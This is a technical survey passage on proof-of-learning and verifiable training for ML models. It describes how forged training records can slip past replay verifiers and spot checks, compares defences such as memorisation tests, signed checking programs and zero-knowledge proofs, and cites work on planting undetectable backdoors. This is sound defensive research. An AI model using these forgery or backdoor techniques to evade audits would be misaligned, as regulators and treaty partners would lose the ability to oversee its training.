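*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that exploits the verifier's tolerance for small replay errors and the fact that the prover supplies the data. In the earlier example, unrelated models were 20 units apart and the verifier accepted errors of up to 0.2. A thief could forge a record of 200 segments, each 0.1 units long, leading from random-looking starting weights to the stolen ones, and list training data that hardly change the weights. When the verifier replays a segment, the weights stay almost where they started, about 0.1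 from the next checkpoint. That is within the tolerance, so the verifier accepts all 200 segments, although no training led from one checkpoint to the next.

The researchers made changes too small to see to ordinary training images until the model's gradient on them was close to zero. In one test, the average loss on the images fell from 0.43 to 0.04. They also chose starting weights that followed the required random distribution but were unusually close to the stolen weights.

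Two versions of the attack were tested on image classifiers. The table's last two columns give the number of steps a false record could contain and still succeed.

| Classifier and data | Steps in the honest run | Altering one batch at a time | Altering 100 batches together |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 78,000 | 1,000–4,000 | 1,000–6,000 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 78,000 | 1,300–1,700 | 1,500–4,000 |
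| ResNet-18, ten classes of ImageNet | 20,200 | 500–3,000 | 500–18,000 |

Shorter forged records had larger replay errors than honest records, and longer forged records took more time to produce than honest training. Altering one batch at a time takes about 31 gradient calculations per recorded step, compared with one in honest training. A forged record of 1,000 steps therefore needs about 31,000 calculations, or 40% of the 78,000 in the honest run.

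Zhang and colleagues reported replay errors rather than pass rates. They counted an attack as successful if its errors were smaller than those of an honest record, because the false record would then pass under any fixed tolerance that the honest one passes. The attack still worked when the owner and the cheat used separate halves of CIFAR-10, so a verifier couldn't expose it by looking for altered copies of the owner's images. But a verifier with a trusted copy of the data could easily detect the changes.

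A more direct attack failed. The researchers trained a new model normally for a while, then tried to reach the stolen weights in one step by altering a single batch. On CIFAR-10, the replay error was 28% of the distance between unrelated models, compared with 3% for a genuine record that took about the same time to produce.

### Why a small tolerance doesn't help

All seven designers of proof-of-learning helped write the next critique, *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022). They argue that the altered-image attack works only against a lenient verifier. On CIFAR-100, it failed when they reduced both the checkpoint interval and the tolerance tenfold, and the verifier should set the interval. They also explain why the single-step attack failed. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers, while an update to ResNet-20 contains about 270,000,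 so altering images can produce only a tiny share of possible updates.

However, they found another attack that needs much less computation and doesn't depend on the interval. The forger again invents closely spaced checkpoints but declares a learning rate so low that no data could move the weights noticeably. The data can then be random. For each recorded checkpoint, this takes at most about as much computation as running the model once on an input. The researchers estimate that, at Zhang and colleagues' settings, altering one batch at a time takes at least 43,100 times as much.

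Fang and colleagues tested this attack on the two CIFAR classifiers, with the tolerance set to 0.8% of the distance between unrelated models. Even with a verifier assumed to replay every segment, the errors were far below the tolerance. The attack exploits the assumption that one fixed tolerance suits every update. An error of 0.1 is small compared with an honest update of 5 units, but as large as the whole update when the checkpoints are only 0.1 apart.

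The researchers therefore suggest a tolerance that depends on the size of the update:

‖g − g′‖ < α · min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

Here g is the recorded update, g′ is the replayed one, and α is a constant. If g′ is almost zero, so is the right side, and the verifier rejects the segment. The rule also limits the angle between the two updates, so a replay can't pass by moving in a very different direction. With α = 1, the rule stopped every attack known at the time, but the researchers couldn't prove that it would stop future ones.

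*OVIG* compares gradients instead of the distance between final weights, partly because distance checks become easier to exploit as the replayed interval grows. *OPEN-1B* (2026) and *ReplayAudit* (2026) report replays that match the original exactly, which would let a verifier reject any mismatch. Neither approach detects false segments that the verifier never replays.

### Why checking the largest updates doesn't help

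Jia and colleagues had acknowledged that a cheat could distract the verifier with large but genuine updates. Fang and colleagues carried out this attack against a verifier who replayed the five largest updates in each epoch. They included five genuine updates per epoch and invented the rest, keeping the invented ones smaller. The verifier therefore replayed only genuine updates and found no errors, but replaying more than five per epoch would have exposed the forgery.

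The attack violated the assumption that the replayed updates represent the whole record. Random selection is harder to manipulate, provided the prover commits to the entire record first. *SciCheck* (2026) gives the example of a trainer who learns, one epoch at a time, which segments the verifier has selected. Once the last selected segment has passed, the trainer can invent the rest of the run without risk of being caught.

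### What a formal guarantee would require

Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently prove that proof-of-learning is secure, because three questions about training remain open.

The first concerns noise. The researchers prove that there is a smallest tolerance that achieves any required rate of accepting honest steps. To calculate it, a verifier would need to know how hardware and software noise varies at every step, and no one has a good enough model of this. If the errors in honest steps can be larger than those in a clever fake, no tolerance will separate honest steps from fakes.

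The verifier also needs to know which updates to replay. Replaying a small selection is as good as replaying them all only if a false update anywhere in the record would always leave an error in at least one selected update. Finding such a selection would require a better understanding of how each update depends on earlier ones.

If a thief found a way to steer a genuine training run towards stolen weights using little computation, even a verifier who replayed every step perfectly could accept it. Linear regression has a single best solution, so any complete training run reaches the same weights. Deep networks have many good solutions, and it is unknown whether knowing one of them reduces the computation needed to find a valid training path to it.

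The researchers' experiments suggest that finding such a path is difficult. They calculated how each CIFAR training image, used alone, would change a model with a different random start. None would have moved the model closer to the target weights, either before training or after 200 epochs, so reordering the data is unlikely to help. They also tried to create artificial data that would move the model to the target weights, but getting closer often increased the training loss. These failures are encouraging, but they don't rule out a better method.

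*PoLO* (2025) avoids replay by embedding a chain of watermarks in the model during training, each derived from the previous stage. The verifier checks only the watermarks and the model's accuracy, so forging updates that would pass a replay doesn't help an attacker. This may help establish who owns a model, but it doesn't check which data the developer used.

### Fixing the start and the data order

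In the attacks with invented checkpoints, the cheat chooses the checkpoints first and then looks for data or settings to explain them. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (2024) calls these reverse-direction attacks. Choi and colleagues try to prevent them with their hash-derived seed, which fixes the starting weights and the data order in advance.

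A dishonest prover could still try many seeds to find one that leads to the desired weights. Choi and colleagues argue that this is hopeless for a typical deep network because of permutation symmetry. Training is as likely to produce a copy of the model with its units reordered as the original, and a layer of just ten units can be ordered in 3.6 million ways. If the weights of these copies are far apart, a random seed is very unlikely to lead near one chosen copy. The argument is informal and doesn't apply to linear regression.

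A prover might also ignore the required order and invent the checkpoints anyway. To detect this without replaying every segment, Choi and colleagues use the tendency of models to remember recent data best. For a passage d and weights W, they define

memorisation(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

and measure how much this rises between the checkpoints before and after the segment that supposedly contained d. Suppose the loss on d falls from 3.20 to 3.10 while the average loss on held-out text falls from 3.10 to 3.08. Memorisation rises from −0.10 to −0.02, an increase of 0.08. The seed also selects the held-out text, so the prover can't pick passages that make the result look better.

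To check the data order, the verifier samples passages from a segment and counts how many have an increase above the median for all the training data. If the model didn't train on them in that segment, each passage has about a 50% chance of being above the median. If 70 out of 100 are above it, the p-value is about 0.00004.

A related statistic estimates how much of the declared data the prover may have skipped:

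λ = share of the segment's passages below a low threshold / share of held-out passages below it

Suppose the threshold is the 10th percentile of the increases for held-out text. In an honest segment, perhaps 0.5% of the passages fall below it, so λ is 0.5% / 10%, or 0.05. If the prover skipped half the data, about 10% of the skipped passages and 0.5% of the others would fall below the threshold, or 5.25% overall. λ would then be 0.525, slightly above the true share of 0.5. Because λ is only an upper bound on the share skipped, a high value is a reason to replay the segment but doesn't prove cheating.

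The full check combines these tests with replay.

1. Calculate the seed from the data, and check that the starting weights and data order match it.
2. Sample 1% of the data in each segment, and apply the two memorisation tests.
3. Look for sudden changes in the loss on held-out text or in the distance between checkpoints.
4. Replay the suspicious segments and a few random ones, and compare the error with the size of the update.

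The random replays are necessary because a prover who added data to every segment would increase all the distances, so none would stand out.

### Which false records the tests caught

Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on GPT-2 with 124 million weights, trained on 8.8 billion tokens in 18 segments. They simulated several kinds of false record.

| What the prover did | Memorisation tests | Other evidence |
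|---|---|---|
| Switched to a different run after the ninth checkpoint | Later checkpoints showed no memory of earlier data | Sudden jump in the weights |
| Invented checkpoints between the fifth and the last | Expected memory of recent data was missing | Loss on held-out text looked normal |
| Skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of one segment | Distinguished all three from honest training | Replay could confirm it |
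| Added 50% more web text to one segment | Found nothing | Distance between checkpoints and replay revealed it |
| Added 5% of computer code to one segment | Found nothing | Distance between checkpoints and replay revealed it |

The memorisation tests can't find added data because the verifier doesn't know which passages to test. Replay can reveal additions, but only in the segments the verifier chooses. The researchers concede that a modest addition to a few segments would go undetected, so the method can't yet detect most copyright violations or small amounts of data that insert a backdoor (a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input). A prover could also make a small direct change to the weights, or use a lower learning rate than declared to hide a larger change.

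The memorisation effect was clearer in larger models. In the Pythia family, the test for skipped data worked well for the models with 410 million and 1 billion weights, but gave a poor upper bound for the one with 70 million. The effect also weakened near the end of training, when the learning rate was low, but was still visible in the 1-billion-weight model.

Choi and colleagues respond to the attacks of Zhang and colleagues and Fang and colleagues mainly with arguments rather than experiments. They did not rerun the attacks that use altered data or chosen starting weights, because the hash-derived seed should prevent them. They also suggest that a cheater could briefly train each invented checkpoint on the declared data to create the expected memorization. This might cause a visible jump in the weights, but they did not test it.

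The memorisation tests take about 1.3% of the computation used for the original training. The verifier calculates four losses for each 1% sample, and each loss takes about a third of the computation of a training step (4 × 1% / 3). Replaying one of the 18 segments would add 5.6%. Liu and Sharma combine quick checks of a model's behaviour with occasional replay, and have tested their method on models with up to 2 billion weights.

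### Making cheating unprofitable

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, set a more modest goal. They consider provers who train models for payment on a blockchain (a shared public ledger) and try to ensure that cheating never pays better than honest work. If provers don't compete for the same task, the expected profit is

Q·R − (1 − Q)·γR − ρ·M

Here ρ is the share of training stages the prover carries out honestly, Q is the chance of passing, R is the reward, γR is the penalty for failing, and M is the cost of the full training. If the prover commits to the record and the verifier then replays α stages chosen at random, Q is about ρ^α.

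Suppose the reward is twice the training cost, there is no penalty, and the verifier replays 10 of 1,000 stages.

| Share trained honestly | Chance of passing | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1.00·M |
| 99% | 90% | 0.82·M |
| 90% | 35% | −0.20·M |
| 50% | 0.1% | −0.50·M |

The verifier doesn't need to catch every cheat. A prover who skips 1% of the work still passes nine times out of ten, but saves too little to justify the risk of being caught.

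The protocol assigns the seed for each stage and requires replays to match, which is meant to remove the tolerance that earlier attacks exploited. But a seed can't remove rounding differences between machines. Zhao and colleagues suggest using high-precision arithmetic and a very small tolerance, so their defence still depends on controlling hardware noise well.

Verifiers also need an incentive to check records. If every prover is honest, a verifier can save money by approving records unchecked, which makes cheating profitable again. To prevent this, provers train some stages with one of two alternative seeds and commit to which stages they changed. These stages are valid training, but a verifier can reliably identify the seed only by replaying them. The verifier earns a reward for each correct answer.

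The researchers tested the scheme on small image classifiers, with 1,000 stages, five verifiers and a fifth of the stages using alternative seeds. When each verifier replayed 50 stages, the system detected nearly all partly false records. Checking an honest record took each verifier 6.1% of the training time, or about 31% for all five combined.

This approach suits a customer who hires an outside provider whose only reason to cheat is to save computation. It works much less well when the prover gains something else from the lie. In the example with ten replays, a prover who falsifies a single stage has a 99% chance of passing. If the prover still pays the full cost of training, cheating becomes worthwhile once the gain from the lie exceeds about 2% of that cost. Replaying 50 stages raises the threshold only to about 11%.

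Zhao and colleagues recognise this problem and calculate how many false stages a prover with outside motives could hide. With 1,000 stages and 50 replays, their bound guarantees a 99% chance of detection by one verifier only if more than 184 stages are false. They suggest also checking for unusually large updates, to limit how much the undetected stages can change the model, but leave this to future work.

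A state that wants to hide a military model from a treaty partner may value secrecy at far more than the cost of the entire training run, so it may forge records even if that costs more than honest training. A larger penalty could help, but the blockchain scheme takes penalties from a deposit paid in advance, and a state might accept losing even a very large deposit. The verifier would then need a high chance of detecting even a few false stages, which requires many more replays or a proof that covers every step.

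## Whether a large training run can be proved at acceptable cost

Replaying more of a run and proving every step cryptographically both take a lot of computation. Honest repetitions also rarely match exactly, so a verifier using replay must accept the small errors that earlier forgeries exploited.

### Why the same step gives different weights

Computers store a network's numbers with limited precision and round after every operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. Working from left to right, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00, then does the same again, for a total of 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01.

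A GPU splits a large sum among thousands of parallel threads, and different types of GPU split it differently. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* describes training the same models on three types of Nvidia GPU with the same software, seed and deterministic settings. Repeated runs on the same type of GPU matched exactly, but runs on different types produced different models.

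To make different chips produce the same results, the researchers calculate with 64-bit numbers and round to 32 bits after each layer. The differences between chips start in the last digits, so rounding usually removes them. Rounding fails when the exact result is close to the boundary between rounding up and rounding down. For example, if the computers rounded to whole numbers, one that calculated 2.4999 would get 2, while another that calculated 2.5001 would get 3.

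The trainer therefore logs whether it rounded up or down, and the auditor copies that choice. But copying would cause an error if the trainer had calculated 2.0001 and the auditor 1.9999. Both should round to 2, but the auditor would copy the trainer's choice to round down and get 1. To prevent this, the trainer marks results that are already close to a whole number as "ignore".

With this log, the auditor's training run matched the trainer's exactly on every pairing of the three GPUs. The auditor had to correct only 20 to 25 values per step, but the trainer couldn't know in advance which ones, so it had to log every value. For GPT-2, the log took up about 20 MB per step, even with small batches. The trainer's run took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as ordinary training, and the audit took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

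Exact matches also make disputes easy to settle. The trainer and the auditor each hash their checkpoints, then hash the hashes in pairs until one value is left, forming a Merkle tree. If their final values differ, they work back down the tree to find the first checkpoint where they disagree. With 1,024 checkpoints this takes ten comparisons, and a judge then repeats only the training between that checkpoint and the one before it. However, the auditor must first repeat the whole run, so this scheme suits a customer who already suspects something is wrong.

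*OPEN-1B* trains a language model with a billion weights using 8-bit integers in its matrix multiplications. Adding integers gives the same total in any order, as long as the total isn't too large to store, so anyone can replay any step exactly on an ordinary processor, an Apple computer or a consumer Nvidia GPU. The developers published a hash for every step and a checkpoint every 100 steps. But the matrix multiplications were several times slower than usual, and the developers could train on only about a tenth of the 4 trillion tokens used for OLMo 2 1B. Their model scored lower on benchmarks as a result.

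### How many steps to replay

If a verifier replays each step with probability p, and replay always exposes a false step, then

chance that k false steps all escape = (1 − p)^k

| False steps | Caught when p = 1% | Caught when p = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.997% |
| 300 | 95% | almost 100% |

A verifier who replays a random 1% of the steps has a 95% chance of catching at least one of 300 false steps, whether the run has 10,000 steps or a million. Sampling therefore works well against large-scale cheating but very poorly against a single false step. To have a 95% chance of catching just one, the verifier would have to replay 95% of the run. A single step can matter, because a batch of 4 million tokens can hold more than 25 books.

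The formula assumes that the verifier selects each step independently. Doing this after training has ended would require a checkpoint for every step. For a model with 2 billion 16-bit weights, the checkpoints would take 4 GB per step, or 4 million GB for a million steps, even without the optimiser state.

Developers therefore save checkpoints less often, and the verifier selects whole intervals between checkpoints to replay. Suppose the developer saves a checkpoint every 100 steps and the verifier replays a random 1% of the intervals. A dishonest developer can put 300 false steps into three neighbouring intervals. The verifier then has a 3% chance of catching any of them, compared with 95% if it replayed the same number of steps selected individually.

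### Checking steps while they are still in memory

Liu and Sharma avoid this problem by selecting steps during training, while the old weights are still available. A small checking program runs on the trainer's computers and writes a signed record of every update. At each step, the program works as follows.

1. Record short summaries of the weights, the optimiser state and the batch.
2. Let the trainer perform the update, and record summaries of the new weights and optimiser state.
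3. Calculate a random-looking number from a hash of the records so far, using a secret that the trainer doesn't know.
4. If the number falls in the lowest 1% of its range, repeat the update and compare the results.
5. Sign the record, together with a hash of the previous one.

Because of the last step, changing one record would invalidate every later one. The program also uses a new signing key for each record and discards the old one, so someone who stole a key couldn't rewrite earlier records. The trainer commits to the result of each update before learning whether the program will repeat it.

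The trainer could also try to hide data inside the training code. To make this difficult, the program saves a compiled copy of the update procedure, measures its size, and uses the same copy for every check.

An outsider can check the finished record without repeating any training or seeing the training data. They verify the signatures, the links between records and the results of the random checks, then confirm that the final weights match a summary in the record.

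### How the weight summaries work

The summary of the weights has to be quick to calculate, but it must also be difficult to change the weights without changing the summary. Liu and Sharma multiply each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix Q with far fewer columns, which gives a set of weighted sums called projections. If δ is a change to one row of weights, the projections miss it only if

δQ = 0

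Suppose a row has three weights and Q has a single column, (1/3, 2/3, 2/3). Changing one weight always changes the projection. A cheat can hide a change by altering two weights, for example by adding 2 to the first and subtracting 1 from the second, because 2 × 1/3 − 1 × 2/3 = 0. In general, if Q has l columns, a hidden change must alter at least l + 1 weights in the row.

This makes hidden changes easier to find with spot checks. When the program repeats an update, it compares all the projections, the complete optimiser state and one weight chosen at random. The more weights a cheat has altered, the more likely the chosen weight is to be one of them.

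To identify the data, the program hashes every run of L consecutive tokens in the batch. It treats the tokens t₁ to t_L as the digits of a number in base a, and keeps the remainder after division by a large prime q:

hash = (t₁·a^(L−1) + t₂·a^(L−2) + … + t_L) mod q

With a = 10 and q = 101, the tokens 3, 1, 4 hash to 314 mod 101 = 11. If the next token is 1, the program can get the hash of 1, 4, 1 from the previous hash by removing the 3, multiplying by 10 and adding 1, instead of starting again at each position. Anyone with a document can hash it the same way and search the record for it. The search can also show that a document is absent, but only from the batches the program recorded.

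### What Liu and Sharma prove, and what they assume

Liu and Sharma prove that an honest record always passes their protocol (completeness). They also prove an upper bound on the probability that a record with k false updates passes, and this bound shrinks as k grows (soundness).

The soundness limit depends on the kind of cheating. Training on undeclared data normally changes the optimiser state, which the program compares in full when it repeats an update, so the usual limit of (1 − p)^k applies to such updates. But a cheat might edit the weights directly, leave the optimiser state correct, and choose a change that the projections miss.

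The guarantee is then very weak. Suppose each row has 2,048 weights, Q has 204 columns, and the model has 2 billion weights. A hidden change to one row must alter at least 205 weights. A random choice among 2 billion would hit one of these about once in 10 million tries, and the program makes that choice for only 1% of updates. The guaranteed chance of detecting any given false update is therefore about one in a billion.

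Liu and Sharma tested whether such changes could do any harm by trying to alter the predictions of a model with 100 million weights on chosen texts, changing the weights only in directions that shouldn't affect the projections. The projections still differed measurably in every result they report. This is encouraging but somewhat surprising, because in exact arithmetic the projections wouldn't have changed at all. A more careful attack might succeed.

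In experiments with added, removed and replaced training data, the detection rates closely matched the theory. The program almost always caught attacks that used as much data as earlier research had found necessary to plant harmful behaviour. These included the data additions that Choi and colleagues' memorisation tests miss.

The overhead was low for a model with 2.02 billion weights trained on two GPUs. Training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more GPU memory. Most of the extra time went on copying the optimiser state and writing the record. These figures come from 100 million tokens of training rather than a complete run, but the overhead per step should stay about the same in longer runs.

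The main weakness is the checking program, which runs on computers the trainer controls. Anyone who could make it sign false records could invent a whole training run. Liu and Sharma obfuscate the program, scrambling its code to hide the keys, and assume that the trainer can't copy, alter or imitate it without invalidating the record. They call this an engineering assumption. They tested the program by having the AI model Kimi K3 attack it for eight hours. The attack failed, but a company or government with a strong reason to cheat could spend far longer, and Liu and Sharma did not commission a professional security audit.

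A protected area of a chip could run the checking program instead, but the verifier would then have to trust the chip's maker. *Optimistic Verifiable Training* also warns that the guarantee disappears if an attacker extracts the secret key from even one such GPU. Liu and Sharma's formal argument assumes a third option, a cryptographic proof that the checking program ran correctly, but the costs they measured are for the obfuscated version.

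The record also doesn't show how the starting weights were produced, so the verifier who receives them has to decide whether they are acceptable. For a model trained from scratch, Choi and colleagues' hash-derived seed would settle the question.

### Replaying outsourced fine-tuning

*ReplayAudit* is for a customer who pays a provider to fine-tune a model and is allowed to see the data and checkpoints. It doesn't require a secret program on the provider's computers. As in *OVIG*, the provider commits to its log before the auditor selects steps at random and replays them.

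For models with 7 to 14 billion weights, 2,100 replayed steps of LoRA fine-tuning exactly matched the originals when run on matching GPUs and software. Training the 7-billion-weight model took 13% longer with texts of 512 tokens and 50% longer with texts of 2,048. Almost all of the extra time came from the deterministic software that exact replay requires.

The auditor can also use the provider's log to decide which steps to check. *ReplayAudit* ranks the steps by how unusual their loss and update size are, and draws about 80% of the sample from the top 15%. The researchers tested this on runs of 100 steps with known violations. They worked out how many steps the auditor must select for a 90% chance of including at least one false step, then timed audits of that size on an honest run.

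| Violation | Random selection | Guided selection | Change in audit time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate quadrupled at 5 steps | 37 steps | 12 steps | −49% |
| Learning rate quadrupled at 10 steps | 20 steps | 6 steps | −67% |
| Update skipped at 5 steps | 37 steps | 46 steps | +38% |

A quadrupled learning rate makes the update unusually large, so the step stands out. None of the skipped updates reached the top 15%, so most of the guided sample was wasted. A real auditor also wouldn't know how many steps were false or how many of those stood out, so couldn't calculate these sample sizes. The provider also writes the log, and might smooth the figures to make false steps look ordinary, much as earlier cheats exploited the rule of checking the largest updates.

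Checking a tenth of the training steps takes more than a tenth of the work, partly because each replay starts at an earlier checkpoint. In one audit of a 7-billion-weight model, the auditor selected 10 of 100 steps and found a false report at the eighth one checked, after replaying 34 steps in total. The audit took 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training.

### What a zero-knowledge proof of training contains

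Replay requires an auditor or a checking program to have access to the data and weights. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by having the prover publish commitments to the weights and data, along with a proof that each training step followed the declared rule. Anyone can check the proof, and a false one has a negligible chance of passing.

*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that proves, for every step of LoRA fine-tuning, that the predictions and gradients were calculated correctly and that the adapter changed by the learning rate times the gradient.

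Most of these calculations are matrix multiplications, in which each entry of the result is a long sum. The prover can confirm a long sum with a method called the sumcheck protocol. Suppose the claim is that

f(x, y) = x + 2xy + 3y

adds up to 10 over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1. The values are 0, 1, 3 and 6, so this is true. The prover convinces the verifier as follows.

1. The prover adds up the two cases of y and sends the result, 4x + 3. The verifier checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 3 and 7, add up to 10.
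2. The verifier picks a random number for x, say 5. The formula gives 4 × 5 + 3 = 23.
3. The prover sends f(5, y) = 5 + 13y. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 5 and 18, add up to 23.
4. The verifier picks a random number for y, say 7, and checks that f(5, 7) equals 5 + 13 × 7 = 96.

A prover who claimed a total of 11 would have to send a false formula in the first round. Two different straight lines meet at most at one point, so the false formula would almost certainly give the wrong value at a random x. The prover would then have to defend another false claim in the next round, and would be caught at the last check. Liao and colleagues choose the random numbers from about 2²⁵⁴ possibilities.

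The number of rounds grows very slowly with the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms needs only 30. At the end, the verifier needs a single value of f, which the prover supplies from the commitment with evidence that it is correct. In practice, the prover also hides the intermediate formulas, because they could reveal something about the weights. Functions such as exponentials don't fit this method well, so the prover instead shows that each input-output pair appears in a public table.

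### Why the proofs are slow

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) gives several reasons why proving training takes so much computation and memory. AI chips are fast because they multiply 8- or 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits. The proof must also cover every intermediate value, including activations and gradients. For one LoRA step on a model with 7 billion weights, this takes about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, which fits on one GPU only because the prover handles one layer at a time. The prover must commit to much of this data and later confirm individual values from it.

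Liao and colleagues measured how long it takes to prove one training step on a single example. For models with 3 to 13 billion weights, the proof took 122 to 249 seconds, and the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. Checking the proof took less than four seconds. According to Xia and colleagues, proving a step takes about a thousand times as long as performing it.

Longer texts take more time and memory. When Xia and colleagues tested Liao and colleagues' system, a step on 2,048 tokens with a 13-billion-weight model took 327 seconds on a GPU with 80 GB of memory and didn't fit on one with 40 GB. The work on the model's fixed weights hardly changed with the length of the text, because LoRA doesn't change those weights. Ordinary pre-training changes every weight at every step, so this work would be harder to reduce.

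At 327 seconds per 2,048 tokens, one GPU would take about 20,000 years to prove a run of 4 trillion tokens. Dividing the work among many GPUs doesn't reduce the total GPU time. This estimate is for LoRA, and proving a run that updates all the weights would probably take more.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reports much shorter times of 17 to 31 seconds per LoRA step on 2,048 tokens, using two to four GPUs. Its method also combines the proofs of all the steps into one file of 4 to 6 MB that a verifier can check in under 0.2 seconds. These figures are hard to compare with the others because Xia and colleagues list the model's size as not reported.

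The field has moved quickly since the earlier systems. In 2024, Kaizen needed 882 seconds to prove one training step for an image classifier with 10 million weights. Liao and colleagues' largest models have more than a thousand times as many weights, though the proofs cover training only a small adapter. Liu and Sharma mention a 2026 proposal by Peigné, Nguyen and Wang for proving frontier training with dedicated hardware, but describe it as a formal sketch.

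Such a proof covers only the calculation the prover encoded. These systems replace floating-point arithmetic with integer arithmetic and approximate some functions. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, this raised the model's perplexity by 2% to 3%. A developer who trained a model without these changes couldn't use these systems afterwards to prove that run, because the encoded calculation would give slightly different weights.

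### Proving the result instead of the training

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids the computation needed to prove each training step by having the trainer prove the finished model's loss on text an auditor chooses. The trainer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the text, so the trainer can't adjust the model to suit the test.

The time needed for a proof doesn't depend on how long the training took. For a text of 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues estimate that a proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Committing to the weights takes a few more minutes for the smaller models, but the trainer has to do it only once. The researchers measured individual operations on artificial data and added up the times, so a complete proof might take longer.

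Although Liang and colleagues call this a proof of training, it doesn't show how the trainer arrived at the weights. A stolen model would pass, and so would a model trained on forbidden data. Liang and colleagues suggest that an auditor could test whether a disputed document was in the training data by asking for the model's loss on it. The proof would guarantee that the loss was correct, which is useful if the weights are secret, but a low loss would still be weak evidence that the model was trained on the document.

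### Comparing the systems

| System | What a successful check certifies | What the verifier relies on | Cost | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Optimistic Verifiable Training* | The whole run followed the instructions | At least one honest auditor with access to the data | Training takes 1.2–1.4 times as long, and the auditor repeats all of it | 117 million weights |
| *OPEN-1B* | Each replayed step is exact | Public data and code | Matrix multiplication several times slower | 1 billion, full pre-training |
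| Liu and Sharma | Randomly checked steps match the record | A program the trainer can't tamper with | Up to 1.19 times the time and 1.11 times the memory | 2 billion |
| *ReplayAudit* | Replayed steps match the sealed record | An auditor with the data, checkpoints and matching hardware | Training 13–50% slower at 7 billion weights, plus replay | 7 billion for a full audit, 14 billion for replay |
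| Liao and colleagues | Every LoRA step was calculated correctly | Cryptography | About 5 to 13 minutes per step, including commitments | 13 billion |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Every LoRA step used committed data | Cryptography | 17–31 seconds per step | Not reported |
| Liang and colleagues | The finished model has a stated loss | Cryptography | 41–131 seconds per test | 13 billion |

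Sampled checks are the only practical option for pre-training at present. Liu and Sharma's method adds less than a fifth to the training time, which many developers could accept if a regulator or customer required it. But its security depends on the obfuscated program, and nobody has tested it at the scale of a leading company's model. Full proofs are realistic mainly for short fine-tuning jobs. At Liao and colleagues' speeds, proving 1,000 steps with one example each would take three to nine days on a single GPU.

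A developer could also combine the two approaches by committing to every step and proving only a random sample. *ReplayAudit* credits this idea to an earlier system, VeriML. The verifier would then need neither the data nor a trusted program. Proving 1% of the steps would cut the 20,000 GPU-years in the example to about 200, which a large company could afford. However, a single false step would again have a 99% chance of going undetected.

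## Whether a developer can prove that nothing else was used

Even a cryptographic proof of every training step covers only the steps the developer declared. But an author or a treaty partner often wants to know whether the developer used any other data for a model, or trained any other model.

It is much easier to prove that a developer trained on a document than to prove that it didn't. If a model reproduces a long passage from a book word for word, that can show that its developer trained on the book. Nothing comparable can show that the developer didn't, because most documents affect a model too little for any test to detect. A claim that "nothing else" was used also covers documents that nobody has thought to test.

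*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes the same asymmetry for states. A government can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but to prove that it lacks one, it has to hand over a great deal of evidence. Even then, a suspicious rival can still suspect that there is a hidden team or building.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that a trainer can plant behaviour in some simple networks that no efficient inspection of the weights and training data can find. The proof assumes that two well-studied mathematical problems (one about lattices, one about finding a hidden group in a random graph) are as hard as experts believe. The result doesn't cover language models, but if the assumptions hold, no efficient inspection can work for every kind of network.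 Goldwasser and colleagues add that a verifier who checks the training instead must also make sure that the random numbers used in it were really random.

### What a complete transcript leaves out

A verifier who confirms every update in a transcript can rule out undeclared data between the starting weights and the final ones. The verifier can also search the listed data for a disputed document, as Liu and Sharma's exclusion queries do.

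But the guarantee covers only training done after the starting weights. If those weights came from an earlier model, the verifier also needs that model's transcript, and so on back to a random initialization.

A forbidden source can also reach a model through another model's writing. Suppose a developer trains model A on a disputed textbook, has it write a million exercises, and trains model B from a random start on the exercises alone. B's training transcript is complete and accurate, and a search for passages from the textbook finds nothing, but B may still have learned much of what the book teaches. Ruling this out would require transcripts for A and every other model that wrote part of B's data. That is hardly possible for text from the web, where chatbot answers are often unlabeled.

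*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a way to follow such chains. Each chip would attach a signed receipt to whatever it produces, including gradients, weights and model outputs, and pass it to the next chip. The receipts are mainly meant to add up all the computation behind a model, back to its random initial weights, but they could also contain hashes of the training data. To show that a developer did not use a certain type of data, the paper suggests verifying that everything came from known, audited data sets, a solution it calls "naive". Someone would still have to audit those sets, which may hold trillions of tokens for a large language model.

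The last gap is that a developer could do a separate, undeclared training run on other computers. An author who objects to one particular model can ignore such a run unless its outputs ended up in that model's training data. But a government worried about a banned military model needs to know whether such a run took place, and no transcript of a declared run can rule it out. A large run does need thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, so the government could look for one by counting chips.

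### Chips that keep samples of what they train

Shavit's proposal uses this fact. It would work as follows.

1. At random moments, a chip's firmware (its built-in control software) briefly pauses the chip and copies the model weights in its memory to the owner's storage. It records a hash of the copy where the owner can't change it.
2. An inspector picks chips at random from a register of all the owner's chips, checks their serial numbers, looks for signs of tampering, and reads the hashes.
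3. For each hash, the owner has to produce the matching weights and a transcript of a training run that leads to them.
4. Both sides check on a cluster they trust that the transcript is genuine, and that the run obeyed the rules.

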